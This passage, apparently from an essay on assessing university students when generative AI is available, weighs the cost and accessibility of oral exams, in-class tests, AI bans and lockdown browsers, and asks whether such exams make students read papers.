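Oral exams take a lot of staff time. At 15 minutes each, a class of 20 takes five hours to examine and a class of 200 takes 50. They add less work if they replace essays that staff would otherwise have to mark. MIT's committee expects its recommendations to require more teaching assistants and class time, and raises the possibility of limiting class sizes.

Tests in class are cheaper, but the committee warns that students have less reason to put effort into long, difficult assignments if exams count for too much, and that short tests leave little time for careful thought. Time is a particular problem with research papers. Students who find papers difficult could hardly read a whole one in a 50-minute class, so teachers would have to use an extract or trust students to read at home.

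These changes can also disadvantage students for reasons unrelated to how well they understand the paper. Timed tests are harder for students who have dyslexia or read in a second language, and handwriting is difficult for those who rely on a keyboard or screen reader. Oral exams can be difficult for students with a stammer, hearing loss or severe anxiety. Extra time, a choice of format or written copies of the questions can help, but they take more planning.

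Restrictions on AI create similar problems. Chicago makes exceptions to its ban for disability accommodations. The University of Reading seems to have wanted to help a wider group. *University of Reading AI Policy*, the company Trinka's copy of the university's wording, suggests that second-language students and those with learning difficulties might use AI to summarise key points from complex articles. But the university's older page, *Using Generative AI Tools at University*, tells students not to use generative AI without their module leader's permission, so a student who found both pages could easily be unsure whether to ask first.

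Software that monitors or locks down students' computers might let them type in an exam without access to a chatbot. But MIT's committee found that current lockdown browsers are unreliable and feel like surveillance. It prefers exams supervised by a person. The Next Web reports that EU law classes AI systems that monitor students during tests as high-risk, which gives their makers and users extra legal duties.

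It isn't clear how much these assessments would increase reading. MIT's committee gives no figures on their effects, and in the study by Strömberg and colleagues, monthly exams without AI didn't stop most established AI users from rushing their homework. So an exam in June may not be enough to make a student read a paper in October. A short question in the next day's seminar about the paper's evidence might work better, because the student would soon find out what the summary had left out.
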